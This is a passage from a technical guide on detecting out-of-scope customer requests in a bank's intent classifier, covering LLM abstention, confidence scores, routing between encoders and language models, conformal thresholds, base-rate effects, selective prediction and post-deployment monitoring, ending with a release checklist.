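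An "unknown" option can also make a model reject too many texts. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested this on reasoning and exam questions. On one set of logic problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 78.4% correctly without the option, but chose "Unknown" 42.4% of the time with it. The behaviour persisted when a synonym or a random word replaced "Unknown". On several sets of exam questions, the model almost never chose the option, so the effect depends heavily on the task. The tests didn't cover intent classification, but a bank should check how many supported requests its prompt rejects.

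Models sometimes answer with a label that isn't on the list. ChatGPT did this for about 8.5% of messages when Wang and colleagues listed all 150 CLINC150 intents. When asked how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100, it answered "math". Software could treat every message given an unlisted label as out-of-scope. This would be right for the prime number question, but would also reject supported requests whose label the model misnamed.

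### Getting a score instead of a label

A plain answer fixes the balance between missed requests and false alarms. If the model rejects a share $r$ of out-of-scope requests and a share $f$ of supported ones, a score of 1 for "reject" and 0 for "accept" has an AUROC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + r - f)$$

For Haiku 4.5 on CLINC150, this is about 91%. This figure describes a single operating point, so comparing it with the AUROC of a continuous score understates what the model might achieve with an adjustable threshold.

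*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compares ways of getting a finer score from open models. It uses five datasets, including CLINC150 with "out of scope" as a 151st label. The AUROCs below are averages over nine models. They measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which is related to out-of-scope detection but not the same.

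| Source of the confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers that agree | 56.9% |
| Percentage stated after the label | 65.8% |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 74.1% |
| Token probabilities of the full labels | about 76% |

Sampling was barely better than chance, perhaps because the models usually repeated the same answer. Token probabilities worked best, but many closed models don't provide them. Replacing each label with a letter lets the model compute the probabilities in one step, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

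If the bank has access to token probabilities, it can use the probability of out_of_scope as the OOD score. Suppose the model gives the question about the electric bill 0.60 for pay_bill and 0.38 for out_of_scope, and gives a genuine payment request 0.98 and 0.01. The top label is pay_bill both times, but a threshold of 0.2 on the out_of_scope probability rejects only the question.

Laskar and colleagues' results suggest that a threshold can make a large difference. JEV labeled only 21.5% of the 144 out-of-scope messages as out of scope, but it assigned a wrong intent with a probability of at least 0.9 to only 12 of the 144. Accepting only intents with a probability of at least 0.9 would therefore have caught 92% of the out-of-scope messages. Based on the reported accuracy at that threshold, it would also have held back roughly a quarter of the supported requests. That is too many to turn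 away, but it might be acceptable if a stronger model or a person handles them.

### Consulting the large model only in doubtful cases

An encoder can handle the easy messages and pass the rest to a language model. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, SetFit processes each message several times with dropout switched on, and the message goes to the language model if the runs give different top labels. With ten runs and Claude 3 Haiku as the language model, the average F1 was 0.696, between SetFit's 0.658 and Haiku's 0.736. The average delay was 1.0 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for Haiku alone.

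This arrangement never passes the encoder's confident mistakes to the language model. The hybrid gained little on shopping questions from a wider range of product categories than the training data, with an F1 of 0.489 against 0.619 for Haiku alone, presumably because SetFit repeated many of its mistakes across runs. For the bank, a distance score may be a better trigger than disagreement between runs, because a near-OOD request can have an unusual embedding even when the encoder is confident about it.

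Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) use a trigger of this kind in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. The trigger measures how badly a combination of typical training embeddings reconstructs the new message's embedding. Llama 3.1 8B then receives only DistilBERT's top three intents, with descriptions, and an out-of-scope option. Limiting the intents to three also solves the problem of long lists. They tune Llama on five messages per intent, using each message twice, once with DistilBERT's candidates and the correct label, and once with three random wrong intents and the answer "out of scope".

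On a company's own data with 42 intents, tuning raised recall from 40.3% to 69.8% when every message went to Llama, and raised accuracy on supported requests from 76.8% to 85.6%. But only about half of the rejected messages were out of scope. The random wrong intents may be part of the problem, since they are usually easier to rule out than the three nearest ones that Llama is given in use.

The next table compares systems on three public datasets from live chatbots, giving accuracy on supported messages first and out-of-scope recall second. The middle row shows the two-step method from *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, which checks the model's choice of intent against hidden states.

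| System | SOFMattress | Curekart | Powerplay11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, prompt only | 84.2%, 46.5% | 86.3%, 37.6% | 68.9%, 20.5% |
| Mistral 7B, then hidden states | 76.7%, 71.5% | 73.6%, 78.2% | 41.1%, 95.0% |
| DistilBERT, then tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9%, 84.0% | 83.0%, 74.4% | 55.7%, 74.8% |

Both additions caught far more out-of-scope messages than the prompt alone, but they also mislabelled or rejected more supported ones. The hidden-state check added about 0.3 seconds per message. Zaera and colleagues don't report delays.

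Errors can also occur before the language model sees the message. At Zaera and colleagues' strictest routing threshold, between 16% and 30% of out-of-scope messages never reached Llama. A shortlist of candidate intents may also omit the right one. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes a system that keeps the most probable intents until their probabilities add up to 0.85. This shortened the list by about 80% on one dataset and 50% on another, but it left out the correct intent for almost one supported message in ten. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) also argues that routing becomes unstable when incoming messages drift from the training data.

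Price is a weaker reason for routing than it was. Rodrigues and Vas put the price of Haiku 4.5 at $0.25 per 1,000 requests, or $250 for a million messages. Delay is harder to avoid, since the slowest 5% of the model's replies took about 1.8 seconds or more. A bank whose customers type their messages might accept that delay and send everything to the language model, while a telephone assistant would have more reason to use an encoder first.

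## Setting the threshold and checking the detector in use

The bank needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. Ideally, it would compare scores for supported requests with scores for the unsupported ones its customers will send, but Lang and colleagues describe the lack of representative OOD data as a major challenge. ID messages are much easier to get, and the bank can set a threshold from those alone.

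### A threshold from ID messages

The bank first sets aside $n$ ID messages that played no part in training the encoder or fitting the score. To aim for a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, it sorts their scores and takes the $k$-th lowest as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 1,000 messages set aside and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 951st lowest score. The detector rejects every message that scores higher, so a new ID message like the ones set aside has at most a 5% chance of rejection. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) uses the same rule to limit how often a detector of machine-written text wrongly flags human writing.

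The rule does not guarantee that the detector will catch OOD messages. A detector that scored messages at random would also have a false alarm rate of about 5%, but it would catch only 5% of unsupported requests.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values give the same guarantee for every false alarm rate at once. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat low scores as signs of an outlier. With the sign reversed, their p-value for a new message $x$ is

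$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : d(x_i) \geq d(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the calibration messages, the ones set aside. If 19 of 999 calibration messages score at least as high as $x$, then $p(x) = 20/1000 = 0.02$. Rejecting every message with $p(x) \leq \alpha$ gives a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$.

The 5% limit on false alarms relies on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the new ID message and the calibration messages is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so it lands in the top 5% of ranks at most 5% of the time. The argument doesn't depend on the distribution of the embeddings, so it holds even when the Mahalanobis score's Gaussian model is wrong. It fails if the encoder trained on the calibration messages, or if customers have changed how they write since the bank collected those messages.

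The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and Bates and colleagues warn that a user with an "unlucky" set may get too many false alarms every day. By standard theory, with a 5% target, 95% of calibration sets of 1,000 messages give a true false-alarm rate between about 3.7% and 6.4%. With 100 messages, the range is roughly 2% to 10%. Bates and colleagues also construct more cautious p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, though these sometimes catch fewer outliers.

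A target false-alarm rate is also hard to hit when scores take few distinct values. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two language models for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o used 10. For Claude, a threshold tuned on validation data to give 1% false alarms gave 4.0% on the test data. The conformal threshold gave 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, because no available threshold gave a false-alarm rate close to the target. Averaging three sampled answers produced more distinct values and raised recall to 73.2%.

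### When foreign messages are rare

The share of flags that are right depends on how common OOD messages are. If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are OOD, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score flagged 92.7% of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries while accepting 95% of in-scope ones. The table shows the results of applying those two rates to the test set and to 10,000 messages, 2% of which are OOD.

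| Messages | ID | OOD | False alarms | OOD caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 test set | 4,500 | 1,000 | 225 | 927 | 80% |
| 10,000 messages, 2% OOD | 9,800 | 200 | 490 | 185 | 27% |

The detector is the same in both rows, but almost three in four flags are wrong in the second. Catching every OOD message would raise the share of correct flags to only 29%. Getting it back to 80% would require cutting the false alarm rate to just under 0.5% without losing recall.

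AUROC doesn't measure whether a detector does this. It averages recall over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 0.5% contributes at most 0.5 points out of 100. A detector that catches every OOD message in that range could have an AUROC only 0.5 points higher than one that catches none. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare OOD messages are or how serious each kind of mistake is. It is useful for comparing scores during development, but a bank should decide whether to deploy a detector based on the error rates at its own threshold.

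If messages can wait for a daily review, the bank can control the share of false flags more directly. It first chooses a limit $q$ on the expected share. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of all $m$ messages, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and flags the messages with the $k$ smallest p-values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the p-values depend on one another because they share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of false flags still stays at or below $q$. The share on a given day can exceed the expected share, and *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops bounds on the actual share.

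The procedure needs a large calibration set. With 1,000 calibration messages, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. When the procedure tests 10,000 messages at $q = 20\%$, it therefore flags either none or at least 50, so it may miss every OOD message on a day with only a few.

### What a flag sets off

A flagged message can lead the assistant to ask the customer to rephrase, to decline to answer, or to pass the conversation to a person. Suppose the action costs $c$ and wrongly acting on an unsupported request costs $m$. Ignoring ordinary classification mistakes, the action is worthwhile if

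$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) > \frac{c}{m}$$

Suppose a wrong action has a loss of 10, a request to rephrase has a loss of 1, and using a person's time has a loss of 5. The assistant should then ask for a rephrasing when the probability that a message is OOD is above 10%, and call a person when it is above 50%. In the example with 2% OOD messages, 27% of flagged messages are OOD, so asking every flagged customer to rephrase lowers the average loss, but passing them all to staff raises it. Rephrasing a balance question doesn't make it one the assistant supports, so the assistant still needs another response if the new message is also flagged.

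This formula uses the probability that a message is OOD, which is different from its p-value. A message with $p(x) = 0.02$ isn't 98% likely to be OOD, and estimating that probability requires labelled OOD messages. A bank without them can instead set the threshold by how many needless transfers its staff can handle. If they can handle 100 per 10,000 messages, the false alarm rate should be about 1%.

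Different thresholds can also trigger different actions. Bista and colleagues let emails with p-values above 0.10 through, send those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and automatically block those below 0.005, though staff can reverse the block. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) similarly matches thresholds to actions for a clinical language model, using a predictor of which queries will end in a rejected answer. A strict threshold, meant for withholding answers, had 88% precision, with three false positives in the test set. A looser one suits warnings and extra checks, since a needless warning is less of a problem for the user than a missing answer.

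den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, used conformal prediction to choose between actions and tested the method on Dutch banking requests from ING. For each request, it produces a set of intents that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The assistant proceeds if the set has one intent, asks a clarifying question if it has up to seven, and otherwise asks for a rephrasing or calls a person. On the ING data, with a 90% target, the sets contained the right intent 91% of the time. Only 25% of requests led to a single intent, and 11% were too ambiguous for a question.

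On CLINC150, conformal prediction detected out-of-scope queries poorly with its ordinary settings, with an F1 of 0.07. The F1 rose to 0.91 after den Hengst and colleagues tuned the settings on out-of-scope examples. The method guarantees that its prediction set contains the right intent at a chosen rate, but only for requests that have a right intent. A confident classifier can still return a single intent for an unsupported request.

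### Abstaining when an answer is likely to be wrong

If the bank cares more about whether an answer is right than about which distribution the message came from, it can use selective prediction and withhold doubtful answers. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and risk is the error rate on those inputs.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a BERT model to find answers in a passage, using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. To decide when the model should abstain, they trained a calibrator, a separate classifier that predicts whether an answer is correct. The calibrator is a random forest whose seven inputs are the five highest answer probabilities, the passage length and the answer length. They trained it on 1,600 held-out SQuAD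 questions and 1,600 questions from another dataset, which always differed from the non-SQuAD dataset in the test.

The table gives coverage, averaged over all 20 pairs of extra and test datasets.

| Confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, extra data used to train the BERT model | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
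| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and extra data | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of right and wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The top probability did worse because the same value corresponded to different accuracy in the two sources. At 0.6, an answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the other datasets, so a single threshold accepted too many questions from the other datasets. The calibrator narrowed this gap, partly by using passage length. Without that input, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. A bank's messages may not have a similarly useful feature.

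Rejecting every question from the other datasets would have discarded many correct answers, since the model got between 18% and 48% of the questions in each dataset right. But the calibrator was little help in detecting questions that the passage doesn't answer. On a version of SQuAD that includes such questions, marking low-confidence ones as unanswerable gave an exact-match score of 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for a majority baseline. A calibrator therefore can't replace an OOD detector, because unanswerable questions look very similar to answerable ones, much as a balance question looks like a transfer request.

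A newer model can also have a higher AUROC than another but lower coverage at the same risk. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested decision models on CLINC150. Kev-9B had a slightly higher AUROC for out-of-scope queries than JEV (93.3% against 92.1%), but at a risk of 5% its coverage was 61%, compared with 93% for JEV, partly because JEV was more accurate.

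### Thresholds that stop working

A threshold can fail on new data even when the detector still ranks texts well. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a RoBERTa detector of AI-written text had an AUROC of 90.8% on Wikipedia text, a new domain for it, but its default threshold of 0.5 was far from a suitable value. *DACTYL* (2025) reports a false positive rate above 90% for another such detector on a shifted dataset.

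*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested thresholds from one classification task on others. Each threshold was the best one that rejected at most 5% of calibration texts whose correct label was among the options. JEV's threshold from DBpedia rejected 69.3% of such texts in an emotion dataset, while its threshold from the emotion data rejected nothing on any task. For JEV and for Laya, an open decision model, six of twelve transfers exceeded 5% false rejections. Recalibrating on 80 pairs of texts from the new task usually helped, but not always enough.

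Changing the list of intents can also change a detector's error rates. When the list grew from two candidate intents to ten on CLINC150, Laya's recall on out-of-scope queries rose from 83% to 99%, but its false rejections rose from 15.2% to 48.8%. JEV's recall fell from 84% to 75%, while its false rejections stayed at about 3%. A bank that adds a balance lookup intent can't predict which way its error rates will move, so it has to measure them.

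Adjusting the probabilities beforehand doesn't solve this. Kev-9B comes with a stored temperature, a number that divides the logits to make its probabilities more accurate. Its developers fitted it on questions with few options. On CLINC150's 150 intents, Rafe and Das found that it raised the calibration error from 0.051 to 0.377. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) moves a fitted calibrator from one question dataset to another and acknowledges that its method then has no finite-sample guarantee.

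According to Bista and colleagues, if the distributions of old and new ID messages differ by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. With a target of $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rate could reach 15%.

### Monitoring and refitting

Monitoring the classifier's confidence may not reveal a distribution shift. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a detector performed much worse than usual on unseen domains, yet gave 99.4% of the texts from those domains a probability below 5% or above 95%.

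The share of messages flagged is more informative, but a rise in it has two possible causes. In the example with 2% OOD messages, the detector flags 6.8% of all messages. A rise to 8% over 10,000 messages is far too large to be chance. It could mean that OOD messages have risen to 3.4%, or that ID messages have drifted and the false alarm rate is now 6.3%. Staff can tell the two cases apart by reading 200 flagged messages, of which about 79 would be OOD in the first case and 46 in the second.

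Missed messages are harder to find because only about 15 of the 9,325 accepted messages are OOD. A random sample of 500 would contain fewer than one on average, so it is better to read the accepted messages with the highest scores and the conversations in which the customer complained or gave up.

After any change to the encoder, the bank must recompute the class means, the covariance and the threshold, because new weights change the embeddings. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the updated model and scoring a fresh calibration set before deploying it. That set shouldn't consist only of messages that the old detector accepted. If the scores haven't changed, such a set lacks the highest 5% of ID scores, so a new 95% threshold would accept only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of ID messages, and the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to 9.75%.

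An overall rejection rate of 5% can also include large differences between groups of customers. If one group sends 90% of the messages and the detector rejects 3% of them, it could reject 23% of everyone else's and the overall rate would still be 5%. The bank should check the rate separately by language, message length and customer group. A group with a much higher rate may need its own threshold, set on its own messages. With 200 messages from a group, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

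Results also vary between training runs. Over ten runs on CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues found that RoBERTa's FPR95 averaged 7.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A threshold set for one run doesn't carry over to another, even with identical data and settings.

### A checklist before release

1. The calibration messages are recent, played no part in training or fitting, and include ID messages that any earlier detector rejected.
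2. On a separate set of ID messages, the false alarm rate matches the target within its margin of error, both overall and for each language, length band and customer group.
3. People have written or sent the near-OOD requests in the test set, and recall on them is acceptable at the chosen threshold.
4. The detector catches more of those requests than MSP does at the same false alarm rate.
5. The bank has worked out hits and false alarms per 10,000 messages for several plausible shares of OOD messages, and staff can handle the total.
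6. Each action is worth its cost at the expected share of correct flags, and the assistant has a next step if rephrasing fails.
7. The results hold over at least five training runs, including the worst.
8. The encoder, class means, covariance and threshold carry one version number, so that nobody can update one without the others.
9. A named person reads flagged and high-scoring accepted messages every week, and a written rule says what change in the flag rate triggers recalibration.
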